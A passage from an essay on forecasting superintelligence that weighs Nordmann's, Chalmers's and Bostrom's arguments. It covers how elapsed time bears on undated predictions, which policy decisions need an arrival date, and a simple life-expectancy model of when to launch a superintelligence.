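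This is partly fair. Lack of proof on either side doesn't make two possibilities equally likely, and Bostrom comes close to suggesting that it does when he calls the two assumptions about equally unwarranted. But "could well turn out to be false" is a claim about probability that can be supported with evidence, and there is far more of that evidence by late 2026 than there was in 2007.

Nordmann accepts the full conditional about ageing as "true and perfectly legitimate", so he need not object to a philosopher who asks whether a simulated brain would be conscious and keeps the question conditional. Saying that we must act now is a problem because it assumes a date without arguing for it. Keeping the thesis separate from the date is a good way to prevent this, since the writer then has to defend the date openly.

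He would rather ask why anyone should accept a particular promise about technology today. That question is easier to ask about superintelligence now than it was in 2007, because companies are raising money and building data centres with the stated aim of creating it. People can ask what those companies owe the public even if the companies never succeed.

Nordmann's point about scarce attention is harder to answer. A defender of speculation can say that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves some effort, as Chalmers does with his 1%. Nordmann could reply that anyone can make up a 1% chance. Assigning a hundred people to each of a thousand imagined disasters would take 100,000 people. Chalmers does better than most because he gives an argument with premises that can be checked. But his argument supports the possibility of superintelligence far better than it supports any particular percentage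 for this century.

### A claim that no year can refute

A prediction that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 is wrong if none exists when 2031 begins. The claim that people will build one someday can't be proved wrong this way, because it has no deadline. Chalmers's "within centuries" could be proved wrong, but probably not in the lifetime of anyone alive now.

The claim isn't immune to evidence, though. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that people will eventually build a superintelligence, and a 40% chance that they will do it by 2100 (both figures are invented). If 2100 comes without one, the 40% has gone. That leaves 40% for a later arrival and the original 20% for never, so the chance that people will ever build one falls to:

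0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 67%

Time passing without success therefore counts against the claim, but only for people who have said how soon they expected success. There is good reason to distrust someone who refuses to give a probability for any date, because they never have to lower their confidence.

The claim that superintelligence is possible doesn't predict that anyone will try to build it, so the passage of time alone hardly counts against it. Other evidence could. If AI systems received a thousand times more computing power and stayed just below the best humans in field after field, that would suggest a ceiling near the human level. If scientists had a complete map of a simple animal's nervous system and every simulation of it behaved nothing like the animal, the argument from brain emulation would look much weaker. A single machine that met the definition would prove the claim true.

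Some defenders would probably explain away the failures by asking for more computing power or a better map. They can guard against this by saying in advance which results would change their minds. Armstrong and Sotala recommend something similar when they ask writers to extract a checkable prediction from even a purely philosophical argument. The advice applies to sceptics too, since "no machine will ever really think" is at least as hard to refute.

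### Which decisions need a date

Nobody can set priorities for long without some view about timing. A danger that is probably ten years away warrants a different budget from an equally terrible one that is probably three hundred years away.

Vague timing can also mislead. Prinz took Chalmers's "within centuries" to mean that superintelligence would not come in the lifetime of anyone alive today, unless people found ways to live much longer. But "within centuries" could include next year. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, when a child born in 2010 would be 90. A reader wondering whether to worry would have got a better answer from that estimate than from the argument.

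How much someone needs to know about timing depends on the decision:

| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Whether a simulated brain should have rights | No date, although the answer must be ready before the first one exists |
| Whether a few people should study how to control a superintelligence | A real chance of its arrival within the time the study would take |
| How much to spend on safety this year rather than later | A probability for each of the next few decades |
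| Whether to spend ten years training as a radiologist | A date for machines that do radiology, which need not be superintelligent |
| Whether a ban on superintelligence would be justified | Usually no date |
| When a ban must take effect | The earliest date with more than a tiny chance |

Few of the philosophers' arguments depend on the median date. Suppose a forecaster's median is 2070, but she gives a 15% chance that superintelligence will arrive within twenty years. If preparation takes twenty years, people who start today still have a 15% chance of being too late. People who wait until 2050 to start because the median is 2070 run a much greater risk, since superintelligence may arrive before they have begun.

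Bostrom's 2026 paper is about a decision that needs no arrival forecast at all: how long people should wait before they launch a superintelligence that they are able to build. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and raises this to 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching increases life expectancy when:

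(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. In a more realistic version, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, though some will die of other causes in the meantime. The best delay is then usually a few years at most. It is longer when the initial risk is very high and research makes slow but useful progress.

The model counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less than a 97% chance of extinction. In a version of the paper he posted on a forum, Bostrom warns that the model leaves out other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

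Bostrom doesn't define superintelligence precisely, because he thinks his reasoning doesn't depend on exactly where the line is. But the 97% limit on acceptable risk depends heavily on what the machine can do about ageing, and a machine could meet the usual definitions without being able to do much about it. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would become (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.
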